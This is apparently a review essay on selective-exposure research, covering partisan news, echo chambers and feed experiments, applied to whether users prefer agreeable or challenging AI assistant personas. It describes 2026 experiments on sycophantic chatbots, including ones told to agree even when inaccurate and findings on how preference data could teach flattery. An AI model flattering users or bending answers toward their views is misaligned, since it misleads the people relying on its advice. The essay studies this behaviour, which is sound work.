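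Garrett recruited 727 readers of two partisan American websites, the left-wing AlterNet and the right-wing WorldNetDaily. Each participant chose an issue and saw the headline, source and a short excerpt of five recent stories about it. They ticked as many as they wanted to read, then rated how much support for their opinion and how much opposition to it they expected in each story. Both ratings ran from 2 to 10.

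Each extra point of expected support raised the odds of ticking a story by about 28%, while each extra point of expected opposition lowered them by about 6%, a drop small enough that it could have been chance. If a participant had a 50% chance of ticking a story, one more point of support would raise that to 56%, while one more point of opposition would instead lower it to just under 49%.

Participants also kept reading stories that turned out to contradict them. They spent about 9% longer on a story for each extra point of opposition they found in it, compared with 2% for each point of support. Garrett notes that people may read opposing arguments slowly because they are looking for flaws, so the extra time doesn't prove they are open-minded. The first result also has a weakness, because participants rated the stories after ticking them and may have persuaded themselves that the ones they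 had picked agreed with them.

These readers should have been unusually likely to avoid the other side, because they already got news from a partisan site and three-fifths called themselves strong partisans, about three times the national share. That makes their tolerance more impressive, but not conclusive. Iyengar and Hahn's Democrats avoided Fox but did not turn to any rival in large numbers, and the voters studied by Chopra and colleagues reacted more to slant against their side than to slant in its favour.

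The most likely explanation is that people tolerate opposition in a story that also contains some support, but are warier of a source they expect to oppose them every time. Garrett expected that people choosing between a source that almost always supported them and one that almost always challenged them would probably choose the supportive one. Choosing between an agreeable AI persona and a challenging one would be roughly the same choice. A persona that criticised a plan but also credited its strengths would be closer to the stories that Garrett's participants were happy to read.

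### Letting people watch something else

Unlike people at home, participants in most of these experiments could not ignore the news altogether. Arceneaux and Johnson (2012), in *Changing Minds or Changing Channels?*, took this choice into account in their experiments on partisan television. In some, participants could use a remote control to switch between political and entertainment programmes. In others, the researchers first asked which kind of programme each person preferred and then assigned one at random, to see how a political programme affected people who would not have chosen it.

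Partisan programmes had less influence when people could choose what to watch. Many participants switched to entertainment, and those who kept watching already held stronger views. Arceneaux and Johnson conclude that the people partisan news would sway most are the most likely to avoid it.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose 80% of people prefer entertainment, and a partisan programme would shift their opinions by 10 points on some scale, but those of the other 20% by 2 points. If researchers make everyone watch the programme, the average shift is 8.4 points. If people can choose, and everyone who prefers entertainment leaves, the average shift across the whole group is 0.4 points. An experiment that assigns everyone an agreeable assistant could similarly overstate its effect on the public if the people it would influence most don't want to use it.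 It could also understate the effect, because the people who are easiest to flatter may be the most eager to choose flattery.

Choosing a programme doesn't always protect viewers from its effects. Good Authority's *The importance of selective exposure* describes an experiment in which participants who could choose what to watch didn't lose trust in government, apparently because people who would have been put off by the political talk show *Hannity and Colmes* tended not to watch it. But people who chose the show still came away less sure that they could influence politics, as did people who had to watch it.

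Arceneaux and Johnson found that making people watch programmes from the other political side hardened their political views. However, these viewers hadn't asked for the programme, and television can't respond when someone objects. A user who deliberately selects a challenging assistant has asked to be challenged, and the assistant can respond to objections.

The standard design leaves out balanced articles as well as entertainment. Brenes Peralta (2017), in *Two sides to every story*, studied balanced political information as something people might choose for its own sake. Many users who could pick a neutral assistant may want neither an ally nor a critic, and an experiment that offers only supporting and opposing articles can't measure how many.

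### From articles to a persona setting

The experiments give good reason to expect users to modestly prefer agreeable personas when they know what they are choosing and have no practical use for criticism. They are much weaker evidence of how many users will end up with an agreeable persona.

Experiments that record a few choices per person can't distinguish a population in which everyone leans towards agreement by the average amount from one in which a third of people always want agreement and the rest don't care. In the first population, a hundred people who each read 30 articles, taking one from every pair, will each read about 20 that agree with them and 10 that don't. If they choose between an agreeable and a challenging persona with the same odds, about 66 will get agreement in every answer and 34 will get none. The total amount of agreement is about the same, but nobody gets a mixture.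 In the second population, the persona setting changes little for the third who always want agreement, because they were already reading only agreeable articles. It changes a great deal for the others, about half of whom would get the agreeable persona by chance.

The timing of the choice also differs. In the laboratory, people state an opinion and choose an article about it a few minutes later. A user who opens a settings page may not be thinking about any particular opinion, and so has none to defend. The preference for agreement should then be weaker than in the experiments, and the user may choose a personality for its humour or brevity instead. The experiments are a better guide to someone who changes the setting in the middle of an argument, or who types "just support me on this" after an unwelcome answer.

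It is also unclear whether the preference would last. Garrett cites earlier research in which people's preference for information that supported their views faded during an experiment. In 96% of the groups that Hart and colleagues analysed, the articles were new to the participants, whereas a user who keeps the same persona for months may tire of its praise. The praise will continue unless the user remembers to change the setting.

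## What people read and watch outside the laboratory

Participants in an experiment spend a few minutes choosing from articles that a researcher has picked. In 2001 Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, warned that the internet would let people choose all day from an almost unlimited supply. He foresaw a situation in which "people restrict themselves to their own points of view". *Ideological Segregation Online and Offline* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2010) quotes this passage and then tests the claim. Sunstein thought that democracy needs unplanned encounters. For example, someone who buys a newspaper for the football results also sees the front page, and someone crossing a park may hear a speech about taxes.

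Ten years later the activist Eli Pariser put more of the blame on software, arguing in *The Filter Bubble* that Google and Facebook were removing opposing views before users could choose. Axel Bruns, a media scholar in Australia, replied in 2019 that this fear went well beyond what the evidence supported.

Reviews of the research mostly support Bruns. The Reuters Institute at Oxford concludes that a small minority of highly partisan people opt in to echo chambers and the vast majority of people don't, but adds that there is little research outside the United States. Hartmann, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 129 studies in *A systematic review of echo chamber research* and trace much of the disagreement to methods and definitions. They report that studies of who connects with whom often find echo chambers, while studies of what people actually see are less likely to. Both findings can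 be true of the same person, since a supporter of the football stadium may follow only fellow supporters online and still hear the opponents' case on the local television news.

### Measuring separation

Gentzkow and Shapiro were the first to measure how far American liberals and conservatives read different news online. They used 2009 data from comScore, a company that tracks browsing with its panel members' permission, and a survey of the political outlook of about 12,000 of those members. They then calculated the share of conservatives in the audience of each of 119 news and opinion sites, excluding moderates.

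Their main measure is the isolation index, which they borrowed from research on racial segregation. A person's conservative exposure is the average share of conservatives in the audiences of the sites they visit. The index is the average conservative exposure of conservatives minus that of liberals. It is 0 if both groups use the same sites and 100 if they share none.

Suppose 100 conservatives and 100 liberals get all their news from two websites, the Post and the Star. The Post has 60 conservative readers and 40 liberal ones, and the Star has the reverse. Then:

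conservatives' exposure = 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 40% = 52%

liberals' exposure = 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 40% = 48%

isolation index = 52 − 48 = 4

These readers prefer their own side's site by three to two, yet the index is only 4 out of 100. With two equal sites, the index is the square of the difference between the two shares, (0.6 − 0.4)² = 0.04, so it stays low until the preference is strong. It would also be 4 if every reader used both sites and made 60% of their visits to their own side's site. Like the laboratory averages, the index doesn't show whether a few people are completely isolated or everyone leans a little.

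The table gives some of the values Gentzkow and Shapiro found. The last column shows how often people would have to choose their own side to produce each value if there were only two equal options.

| Setting | Isolation index | Own-side choices per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcast television news | 1.8 | 57 |
| Cable television news | 3.3 | 59 |
| Online news | 7.5 | 64 |
| National newspapers | 10.4 | 66 |
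| People at work | 16.8 | 70 |
| Neighbours | 18.7 | 72 |
| Family | 24.3 | 75 |
| Trusted friends | 30.3 | 78 |

Participants in laboratory experiments choose agreeing articles about 66% of the time on average, which would give them an index of about 10. Online news reading in 2009 was a little less divided than that. The comparison is loose, because a reader may choose a site for its sports pages or crossword, but it doesn't suggest that people are far more selective at home than in experiments.

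Friends and relatives look much more segregated than websites, but that comparison is weaker than the others. It comes from a survey in which people counted the acquaintances they were "pretty certain" were strongly liberal or strongly conservative. Counting only people with strong views probably exaggerates the separation.

The online figure was low for two main reasons. Most people read a few large, fairly centrist sites, and people who visited partisan sites usually visited others too. Visitors to conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck's site were more likely than the typical online news reader to have visited the *New York Times*. Someone who read only the *Times* online would have had a more liberal news diet than 95% of online news readers.

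Some of this mixing happened without anyone choosing it. Zuckerman (2010), in *the partisan internet and the wider world*, points out that the two largest sites, AOL News and Yahoo News, were often the home pages that internet providers had set in advance. Most people kept the default, which brought liberals and conservatives to the same pages. Without these two sites, the index rises from 7.5 to 11.3.

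In 2016, Seth Flaxman, Sharad Goel and Justin Rao published a study of 50,000 Americans who regularly read news online. The two political sides differed more in what they read when they reached articles through social networks or search engines than when they went directly to a news site. But they also saw more from the side they liked less. Both can happen because someone who always opens the same moderate home page sees neither side's fiercest writing, while someone who follows links sees some from both, though more from their own. People still did most of their reading by going directly to the home pages of their favourite, usually mainstream, outlets.

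### A moderate majority and a partisan minority

Averages like these can conceal a small group with very one-sided habits. In *(Almost) Everything in Moderation*, Guess (2021) used two large sets of browsing data to score how far left or right each person's media diet was, and compared the scores of Democrats and Republicans. The two distributions overlapped by nearly 65% in 2015 and roughly 50% in 2016, an election year. An overlap of 100% would mean the distributions were identical, and 0% would mean they shared no scores. Most people were near the middle, while a small group of partisans accounted for a disproportionate share of the traffic to slanted sites. Guess told Princeton Alumni Weekly that perhaps 10% of social media users live in ideologically isolated bubbles, and that the rest either get a healthier mix or pay little attention to politics.

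In *Partisan Enclaves and Information Bazaars*, Tyler, Grimmer and Iyengar tracked the browsing of about 1,000 Americans during the 2016 campaign and found far more partisan news reading than earlier studies had predicted. Those studies had implied that most Republicans preferred neutral sources to news like Fox's.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as news. Mangold, Schoch and Stier (2024), in *Ideological self-selection in online news exposure*, combined surveys with the browsing records of more than 7,000 people in France, Germany, Italy, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States. They separated political articles from those on topics such as sport and weather, and varied how long a visit had to last to be counted. In all six countries, liberals and conservatives were further apart in their political reading than in the rest of their news reading. In the US, the isolation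 index for political articles approached 30 when only visits of at least two minutes counted. That would mean choosing one's own side about 77% of the time if there were two equal options. On average, a single camp (left, centre or right) supplied between about 75% and over 90% of a person's political news, depending on the country and the length of visit.

But few people read much political news. In each country, at least half of the participants never spent two minutes on a single political article during the three-month study. People are most selective about subjects they care about, and most don't care much about political news.

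More Americans get a one-sided news diet from television than from the internet. Muise, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying partisan news diets in Web and TV audiences*, used two panels, each with tens of thousands of American adults a month, from 2016 to 2019. They counted people as segregated in a month if at least half of their news time went to partisan sources on one side. About 17% of Americans met this definition through television and about 4% through a computer. These numbers depend heavily on which sources count as partisan. If CNN doesn't count as left-wing, the television figure drops to about 12%. The online panel also didn't include news read or watched on phones.

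Muise and colleagues then looked at how long people kept one-sided diets. Of those who had just begun one online, only 21% on the left and 29% on the right still had it the following month. After six months, the figures were 2% and 6%. Television viewers were more likely than online readers to keep a one-sided diet for six months, about ten times as likely on the left and four and a half times as likely on the right. Muise and colleagues suggest that inertia is part of the reason, because a viewer who settles on a channel gets more of the same without choosing again.

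### Separation inside a single source

Most of this research gives every article from an outlet the same political score. That works badly if liberals and conservatives read different things in the same newspaper. Braghieri, Eichmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Article-Level Slant and Polarization of News Consumption on Social Media*, trained a language model on experts' ratings and used it to score the political slant of about a million articles that around 100 American outlets published in 2019. About 70% of the variation in slant was between articles in the same outlet.

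They then compared the articles that Republicans and Democrats read on Facebook. The average difference in slant was 89% as large as the difference between an average *New York Times* article and an average Fox News one. It was 53% larger than when each article was given its outlet's average score. Outlet averages miss differences within an outlet, such as when a Democrat reads a left-wing *Times* columnist and a Republican reads a right-wing one.

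This happened mainly on social media. When people went directly to an outlet's home page, Democrats and Republicans who used the same outlet read articles with almost the same slant. Overall, the slant of what Democrats and Republicans read still differed nearly as much as it did among people who came from social media, because they chose different outlets. Deliberate choice can therefore divide people's reading about as much as a feed does.

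Counting how many people select each persona would be like scoring newspapers by their average article, since one agreeable persona can side with everybody.

### Users' choices and algorithms' choices

To find out whether people or software do the selecting, researchers need to know what people saw as well as what they clicked. For *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*, Robertson, Green and colleagues (2022) asked volunteers to install a browser extension that saved the Google results on their screens. They recorded results for 276 people around the 2018 US elections and 459 in 2020, and collected general browsing histories from somewhat larger groups. Each news site had a score from −1, if only Democrats shared it on Twitter, to 1, if only Republicans did. The table shows the gap in these scores between the average strong Republican and the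 average strong Democrat.

| News sources | Gap in 2018 | Gap in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| In the results Google showed | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| In the results people followed | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| In all their browsing | 0.206 | 0.134 |

Google showed the two groups nearly the same sources. The gap in 2020 was close to the difference between the *Washington Post* and the *New York Times*. The small differences in what Google showed people were partly due to their age and search terms. The links people clicked were more partisan, and their wider browsing was more partisan still. Even so, the 2020 browsing gap was only about as large as the one between Fox News and the further-right site Breitbart. Robertson and colleagues also found that in both years, about 12% of participants accounted for 90% of all visits to unreliable news sites.

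Search may even lead people with different politics to the same news sites. According to *Search engine effects on news consumption* (2022), news sites had more politically mixed audiences among visitors who arrived through Google Search than among those who arrived without it. On a political scale from 0 to 10, the variance of a site's audience averaged 3.59 with Google Search and 2.92 without it.

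Facebook is more divided. González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Ideological Segregation In Exposure To Political News on Facebook*, analysed data on 208 million American users during the 2020 election. They compared the political news that could have appeared in people's feeds, the news that did appear, and the news that people clicked, liked or shared. Segregation was already high in the news that could have appeared, and it rose at each step. A large group of sources had almost entirely conservative audiences, with no equivalent among liberals, and this group accounted for most of the stories that Facebook's fact-checkers had rated false.

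Messing (2023), in *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'*, disputes that the rise between the first two steps is evidence that Facebook's algorithm was dividing people. The rise appears when researchers group posts by website, but not when they look at each article or video separately. YouTube, for example, looks politically mixed as a website because both sides watch it, although they watch different videos. Grouping posts by website therefore makes the news that could have appeared look more mixed than it was. Messing is not a neutral party, having once worked at Facebook and co-written an earlier study that played down the algorithm's role. But the article-level figures come from González-Bailón and colleagues, who also warn that website-level figures understate segregation.

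David Lazer, one of the study's leaders, told Northeastern Global News, in *Democrats and Republicans consume very different news content on Facebook, researcher says*, that pages and groups were responsible for much of the segregation, more than posts from other users. Braghieri and colleagues estimate that the articles in people's feeds account for 83% of the partisan gap in what they click.

Most of the separation on Google comes from what people do after they see the results, while most of it on Facebook is already present in what they are shown. This is probably because Google responds to a new search each time, whereas Facebook draws on friends, pages and groups that the user chose earlier and may have forgotten. A saved persona is more like a followed page than a new search, because the user also chose it earlier.

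### Looking away from bad news

People can also avoid unwelcome information by reading less or reading about something else. In *Partisan temporal selective news avoidance*, Heseltine, Barnehl and Wojcieszak looked for this in 27.6 million website visits by 2,462 Americans over nine months of 2019. They trained software to recognise articles that were negative about either party, then tracked what people read on days when the news was bad for their side.

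*Democrats and Republicans show different reactions to unfavorable news* (Petrova, 2026) reports that when the news was bad for Democrats, Democrats read as much news as before but moved from politics and economics to lighter subjects. When it was bad for Republicans, Republicans read slightly more, mainly from conservative outlets. Only the Republicans' reaction fits the usual picture of an echo chamber. A study that recorded only which outlets people chose would have missed the Democrats' reaction.

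Both groups stopped reading sooner after opening an article that was negative about their own party. Yet the articles they read before stopping included more politics and more negative stories, so they weren't simply avoiding such news. The study covered only reading on computers in 2019, when Donald Trump's first impeachment made the news consistently worse for Republicans. The differences between Democrats and Republicans may therefore reflect that year's news more than party affiliation.

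*Temporal Selective Exposure* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion from seven decades of American election surveys and the reaction to the 2008 collapse of the bank Lehman Brothers. Partisans differ in when they follow the news as well as which sources they use. This may be why people who use a fairly balanced mix of sources still disagree so much about how the country is doing.

A user who dislikes an assistant's answer can likewise close the conversation, or go back to asking about recipes, without changing the persona setting.

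### Experiments that changed what people saw

Browsing records can't show whether one-sided news changes people's minds. For that, researchers have to change some people's news at random.

The largest experiment of this kind took place on Facebook around the 2020 US election. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta, Facebook's owner, to reduce by about a third what some 23,000 consenting users saw from friends, pages and groups on their own political side. The change lasted three months. These users saw more from the other side and less uncivil language. But on eight measures, including hostility to the other party, extremity of opinion and belief in false claims, Nyhan and colleagues detected no difference between them and users whose feeds had not changed.

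Two related experiments also did not change political attitudes, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown*. One removed reshared posts, and the other showed posts in chronological order instead of ranking them by algorithm.

In a 2018 experiment, published in 2021, the economist Ro'ee Levy added sources instead of removing them, inviting American Facebook users to follow either several liberal or several conservative news outlets. Many accepted, and then visited those outlets' websites more often. People offered outlets from the other side became slightly less hostile towards the opposing party, but their opinions on political issues didn't change. Facebook's algorithm also showed users fewer posts from outlets they disagreed with, even after they had chosen to follow those outlets.

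The political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla changed people's viewing much more. In September 2020 they paid regular Fox News viewers $15 an hour to watch CNN for up to seven hours a week. After a month, these viewers knew more about stories that Fox had hardly covered, and some of their political views had moved away from those of other Fox viewers. Messing describes the effects as generally depolarising, although the standard measures of hostility between the parties didn't change. Most viewers went back to Fox when the payments stopped.

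Taking people off a platform altogether has given a less certain result. Messing discusses an experiment in which Americans deactivated Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. They ended up less informed and, on a combined measure, less polarised. But that measure included how much news people saw from their own side, which is a possible cause of polarisation rather than a form of it. Without that item, the effect was no longer statistically significant.

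### Why attitudes moved so little

One explanation is that political news is a tiny part of most people's lives. *No Polarization from Partisan News*, a study of browsing records and opinions over time, found that neither agreeable nor opposing news sites made people more polarised. Politics and partisan news accounted for less than 2% of participants' online activity. If they also accounted for less than 2% of time online, someone online for three hours a day would spend less than four minutes on them. Changing a third of that would affect little more than a minute a day, while Broockman and Kalla's viewers could watch CNN for an hour a day. This difference in exposure is probably the main reason their experiment had an effect and the Facebook one had no measurable effect.

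Another explanation is timing, since most people have already heard the arguments many times by the autumn of a presidential election. The Polarization Research Lab summarises a browsing study from August to October 2016 in which people's news became more partisan without making their views of the candidates more extreme. The researchers suggested that people had mostly made up their minds before the study began. The 2020 Facebook experiments had the same problem. They show only that changing someone's feed in October of an election year does little, which doesn't mean that feeds never matter.

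The experiments were also short compared with the habits they tried to change. Messing cites a critique by Dean Eckles and Tom Cunningham, who argue that the data are too noisy to reveal small effects that might build up over time. If one-sided news shifted opinions by 0.01 standard deviations a month, the shift after three months would be 0.03, which even a large experiment could miss. After ten years it would be 1.2, if none of it faded. Some almost certainly would fade, but a three-month experiment can't show how much.

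Removing like-minded content does not reverse the effects of having seen it for years. Each participant's friends and favourite channels also stayed the same, so these experiments can't show what would happen if everyone's news changed at once. But they are evidence against the strong claim that like-minded content quickly makes people more extreme.

There is less reason to expect such small effects when people ask an assistant about their own lives. The voters in these studies had spent months or years hearing about the candidates from many sources. Someone deciding whether to stop speaking to their sister may have only two or three sources of advice, including the assistant. If they discuss it with the assistant for an hour, their exposure is closer to that in the CNN experiment than to seeing a few altered posts. But they also know their sister far better than most voters know a candidate,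 which may make them hard to sway. We can't tell from research on political news which of these differences matters more.

### Private conversations and accidental exposure

The strongest reason to expect moderate results with assistants is that most people's preferences are moderate and most of their questions have nothing to do with their beliefs. But the news diets in these studies were moderate partly because people encountered disagreement without seeking it, which may not happen with assistants. People saw a home page their internet provider had chosen, search results from outlets they never visited on purpose, or a post from a cousin with different politics.

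A user talking to an assistant usually supplies the subject and the facts, and gets one answer instead of a page of competing results, with nobody else there to object. A saved persona also seems likely to last, more like one-sided television viewing than one-sided online reading, unless the user regularly consults a second assistant.

A company could restore some of the accidental exposure by designing an assistant that, unprompted, mentions the best objection to a plan or asks what the sister would say. That exposure would depend on how the company designed the persona, whereas Sunstein's newspaper reader saw the front page even if nobody had considered what that reader needed to hear.

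Separation between users of assistants will also be harder to detect. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, note that people generally use assistants in private, and that companies disclose little about how they use people's feedback. Differences could grow without users or even the companies noticing. Robertson and colleagues needed only a browser extension and a few hundred volunteers willing to share their search results. An equivalent study of assistants would need people to share conversations about their health, money and marriages, and those who agreed might differ from those who refused.

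## Experiments offering a choice between agreeable and challenging assistants

In 2026, several research teams asked people to compare AI assistants that differed in how much they agreed with the user. Two of the largest experiments seem to contradict each other. In one, most people chose the most agreeable assistant, while in the other, people slightly preferred an ordinary chatbot to a more flattering version of it.

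### A choice of three

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) asked 500 American adults to describe a personal situation they wanted advice on. Participants discussed it for three turns each with an agreeable, a neutral and a challenging assistant, then said which one they would most like to keep talking to. The assistants appeared in random order as Models A, B and C, so participants could judge them only by their answers.

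Of the 500 participants, 273 (54.6%) chose the agreeable assistant, compared with the roughly 33.3% expected by chance. The margin of error is about 4.4 percentage points, so the true share could be anywhere from about 50.2% to 59%. The reported test statistic implies that the neutral and challenging assistants each received between 20% and 25% of the choices. Neither the topic nor the order in which people tried the assistants made a detectable difference.

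Among the participants who chose either the agreeable or the challenging assistant, about 70% chose the agreeable one. In Hart and colleagues' meta-analysis, the equivalent figure for articles that agreed with the reader's views was about 66%. People who have just tried two assistants therefore seem to prefer the agreeable one roughly as often as students prefer agreeable articles, though a large minority in both cases choose something else.

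Ibrahim and colleagues gave all three assistants the same instructions about tone and style because they wanted to test agreement, not friendliness. But an assistant that supports everything a user says will probably still seem warmer than one that doesn't.

### Feeling understood

People who chose the agreeable assistant were more likely than the other two groups to say that it had understood them best, and more likely than people who chose the challenging one to say that it was the easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging assistant more often said that it gave the most objective advice. The three groups were about equally likely to say that their choice had given the most useful advice, so usefulness doesn't explain why the agreeable assistant was chosen most often, though many participants may have cared about it.

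An assistant can show that it understands a user's problem and still disagree with them, but the neutral assistant in this experiment had little chance to do that. Ibrahim and colleagues had GPT-4o write the neutral assistant's replies, then used a second step to remove any validating or affirming language. That step may have removed an opening sentence about how exhausting the situation sounded. The challenging assistant had a hidden instruction to point out flaws and contradictions in the user's reasoning. Participants could therefore choose an assistant that affirmed them, one with the affirmation removed, or one that looked for mistakes, but not an ordinary chatbot.

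People may not predict this preference in themselves. In another of the team's studies, 228 people rated how important different kinds of support would be if they discussed a problem with an AI or with someone close to them. They wanted more emotional support (d = 0.77) and recognition of their strengths (d = 0.64) from a person than from an AI, but their ratings for practical advice and new perspectives did not differ significantly. Another 391 people talked to either an agreeable or a neutral assistant. Those who talked to the agreeable one rated it higher for emotional support (d = 0.54) and recognition (d = 0.73), but not for practical advice.

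The agreeable assistant was better at the things people had mostly wanted from friends, but no better at giving advice. Someone choosing a persona in advance might ask for one that gives good advice, then find after a few conversations that they prefer the one that makes them feel understood.

Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) describes research in which people also preferred an agreeable AI, even though it made them less empathetic. In Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week study, people felt increasingly understood by the agreeable assistant, so its appeal may not fade quickly.

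### Thirty decisions, with and without a chatbot

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested whether a sycophantic chatbot pushes people further in the direction they already lean. In March 2026 they recruited 1,510 Americans and gave each of them ten decisions from a set of 30 that economists had used before. Most involved real money. Participants estimated a tax bill, for instance, or divided money between a savings account and the stock market. In another task they had $3 and could send some of it to a stranger, who would usually receive double the amount.

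For each decision, participants first said which way they were leaning, such as towards sending a little or a lot. The researchers then randomly assigned them to no chat, a chat with a baseline chatbot or a chat with a more sycophantic one. Chats lasted up to four minutes, and participants made their final decision afterwards. The two chatbots had the same instructions, except that the more sycophantic one was also told to make participants feel confident about their leaning and their reasons for it. Each participant made at least three decisions under each condition.

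The baseline chatbot was already sycophantic. Of the considerations it raised, 62% supported the participant's leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic version. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies, and all of them gave more support than opposition. About two-thirds were less sycophantic than the baseline, and none matched the more sycophantic version. The baseline is therefore a fair stand-in for an ordinary assistant.

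To measure polarisation, Conlon and Schwardmann compared the final decisions of people who had leaned up (towards sending more money, for example) with those of people who had leaned down. Without a chat, the two groups ended up 1.03 standard deviations apart. A chatbot's effect on this gap is

change in gap = change among people leaning up − change among people leaning down

With the baseline chatbot, each group moved towards the other, and the gap between them narrowed by about a fifth, or 0.22 standard deviations (−0.113 − 0.103 = −0.216). With the more sycophantic chatbot, the gap narrowed by only 0.033 standard deviations (−0.012 − 0.021 = −0.033), which could easily be chance. More sycophancy therefore cancelled most of the moderating effect but didn't widen the gap.

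The baseline chatbot narrowed the gap in 25 of the 30 tasks, although the effect was clear in only ten. In one task, where people said how much they would pay for two bags of coffee, there was some evidence that it widened the gap.

A chatbot can favour the user's side and still mention something the user hasn't considered. When one participant was leaning towards committing to many paid counting jobs, the baseline chatbot said this could increase their earnings but warned that repetitive work can become tedious. In tasks with a correct answer, people's errors were 0.12 standard deviations smaller after a baseline chat than without one. The more sycophantic chatbot seems to have reduced errors less, but it increased people's certainty more.

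When a task has no correct answer, it is less clear that making people's choices more similar is good. Someone who had meant to give a stranger most of their money, and gave less after the chat, moved closer to other people's choices but not necessarily to their own values.

### What experts expected

Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 researchers, mostly in economics, psychology and computer science, and asked them to forecast the results. Most (85%) correctly expected the chatbot to be sycophantic. But 82% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push choices further apart, when in fact it pulled them together. Only 10% predicted that it would pull them together by at least as much as it did. Senior researchers did no better than junior ones.

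Most of those who did expect choices to converge expected this because they wrongly thought flattery would backfire, so that more sycophancy would reduce polarisation. Only six of the 249 predicted both that the ordinary chatbot would make choices converge and that sycophancy would work against this.

These errors are a reason for caution about the next step in the worry over personas, that an assistant which mostly agrees with people must make them more extreme. Whether it does also depends on what else it tells them.

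### Demand for more flattery

After each chat, participants rated how useful and enjoyable it was, and said whether they wanted the same chatbot or a different one for a later task. About half of the chats used GPT-4o and the rest used the newer GPT-5.2, so we can compare the effect of extra flattery with that of a better model.

| Measure | Average | Effect of more sycophancy | Effect of the newer model |
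|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness, out of 5 | 3.52 | −0.07 | +0.18 |
| Enjoyment, out of 5 | 3.51 | −0.03 | +0.12 |
| Wanted the same chatbot again | 65% | −1.5 points | +5.3 points |

The extra flattery made very little difference. The fall of 1.5 points could be chance, but with about 10,000 chats, the experiment would have detected even a modest preference for more flattery.

However, the question about the next chatbot was rather crude. Participants didn't know how the chatbots differed. The researchers acted on the answers of only 1% of them, and anyone in that group who had asked for a different chatbot got both a different model and a different level of sycophancy. Someone who liked GPT-5.2 but not its compliments couldn't ask for the same model with fewer compliments.

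Conlon and Schwardmann tested whether people turn to AI mainly for the decisions where it does the most harm, which could happen even if they don't want a more flattering chatbot. They asked participants whether they would rather discuss the current task with an AI or save the conversation for a later one. Participants didn't favour AI for the tasks where it polarised them most. If anything, they favoured it for tasks where it did more to bring choices together. They wanted it more often for complex tasks and those with a correct answer, and less often for moral ones. AI also did more to bring choices together among people who used it at least once a week.

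These answers show which of several paid tasks people wanted help with. We can't use them to predict when someone at home will open ChatGPT, and few people there would be choosing between a tax calculation and a gift to a stranger.

### Rating one assistant at a time

Some experiments assign each participant one assistant and ask for ratings. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026) had 1,000 people in Britain spend three to five minutes discussing a topic, such as space exploration or animal research, with an AI. The AI argued a randomly chosen side and behaved like either an extrovert or an introvert.

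People rated the AI higher when it shared their opinion. For each standard deviation increase in agreement, ratings rose by 0.22 standard deviations for trust, 0.19 for competence and 0.16 for satisfaction. Matching personalities didn't have the same effect. Introverts and extroverts liked the extroverted AI equally, and introverts liked the introverted one less than extroverts did. Persona menus let people choose an assistant's manner, but these results suggest that users respond more to whether it agrees with them.

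Participants also thought the AI was more persuasive when it agreed with them, but they changed their opinions more when it disagreed. Part of that change may be regression to the mean, because people who give a strong opinion once often give a milder one when asked again. Still, people seem to be bad at judging which assistant has influenced them.

Eder and colleagues didn't include an AI with no opinion, so their results can't show whether people were rewarding agreement or penalising disagreement. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, came closer to separating the two. They had 200 Americans each discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The baseline version had no special instructions. The "objective" version was instructed to put accuracy ahead of agreement, the mildly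 sycophantic one to be supportive and criticise only gently, and the strongly sycophantic one to agree even when that meant being inaccurate.

The objective version took the user's side 55% of the time on one set of test questions with two possible answers, where 50% would mean no bias towards the user. The baseline did so 72% of the time and the strongly sycophantic version 90%. On five-point scales, participants rated the objective version lower than the baseline by 0.78 points for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust. They didn't rate either sycophantic version significantly differently from the baseline. With only about 50 people per version, the experiment could have missed a real difference of a quarter of a point, but Conlon and Schwardmann's much larger experiment also found no preference for extra flattery.

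Naveed and Fain told the objective version to remain respectful, but participants found it less respectful than the other versions. Participants may have disliked the disagreement itself or the way the assistant expressed it, and the experiment can't separate the two.

LaMontagne's *AI Sycophancy* describes an experiment in progress by researchers at MIT, who distinguish numerical sycophancy, where the AI moves its answer towards what the user believes, from verbal sycophancy, where it adds praise or reassurance. Suppose someone thinks a house is worth £400,000, but the evidence suggests £350,000. A numerically sycophantic AI might say "£380,000", while a verbally sycophantic one might say "Great instinct, but it's closer to £350,000." If people turn out to want only verbal sycophancy, companies could satisfy them without making answers less accurate.

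### Choosing between two answers

Companies also train models on people's choices between pairs of answers, and these choices are another source of evidence. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examines three collections of them, including one from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from different models. On average, people slightly preferred the more validating answer, and this preference was often strongest when the user was right. Preferred answers were only a little more likely than rejected ones to contain inappropriate agreement in two of the collections, and hardly more likely in the third.

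Raters in these collections don't seem to like flattery for its own sake. A model trained on their choices could still learn to flatter users if it learned that agreement earns a high score without also learning that the user has to be right.

When people reward an answer that agrees with them, they may do so because they believe it is correct. Caprini, Goldberg and Jimenez Duran (2026), in *The supply and demand of AI sycophancy*, designed an experiment to separate this belief from a liking for agreement. Their plan, registered in May 2026 before they collected the main data, calls for 800 Americans to answer 30 multiple-choice questions each, on either English and mathematics or political and social facts. After each question, participants see an AI's answer and give it up to five stars. The AI's answer may agree or disagree with theirs, and may be right or wrong. To encourage honest ratings,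 the researchers ask participants what kind of answers they would want from their own assistant and attach incentives to their replies.

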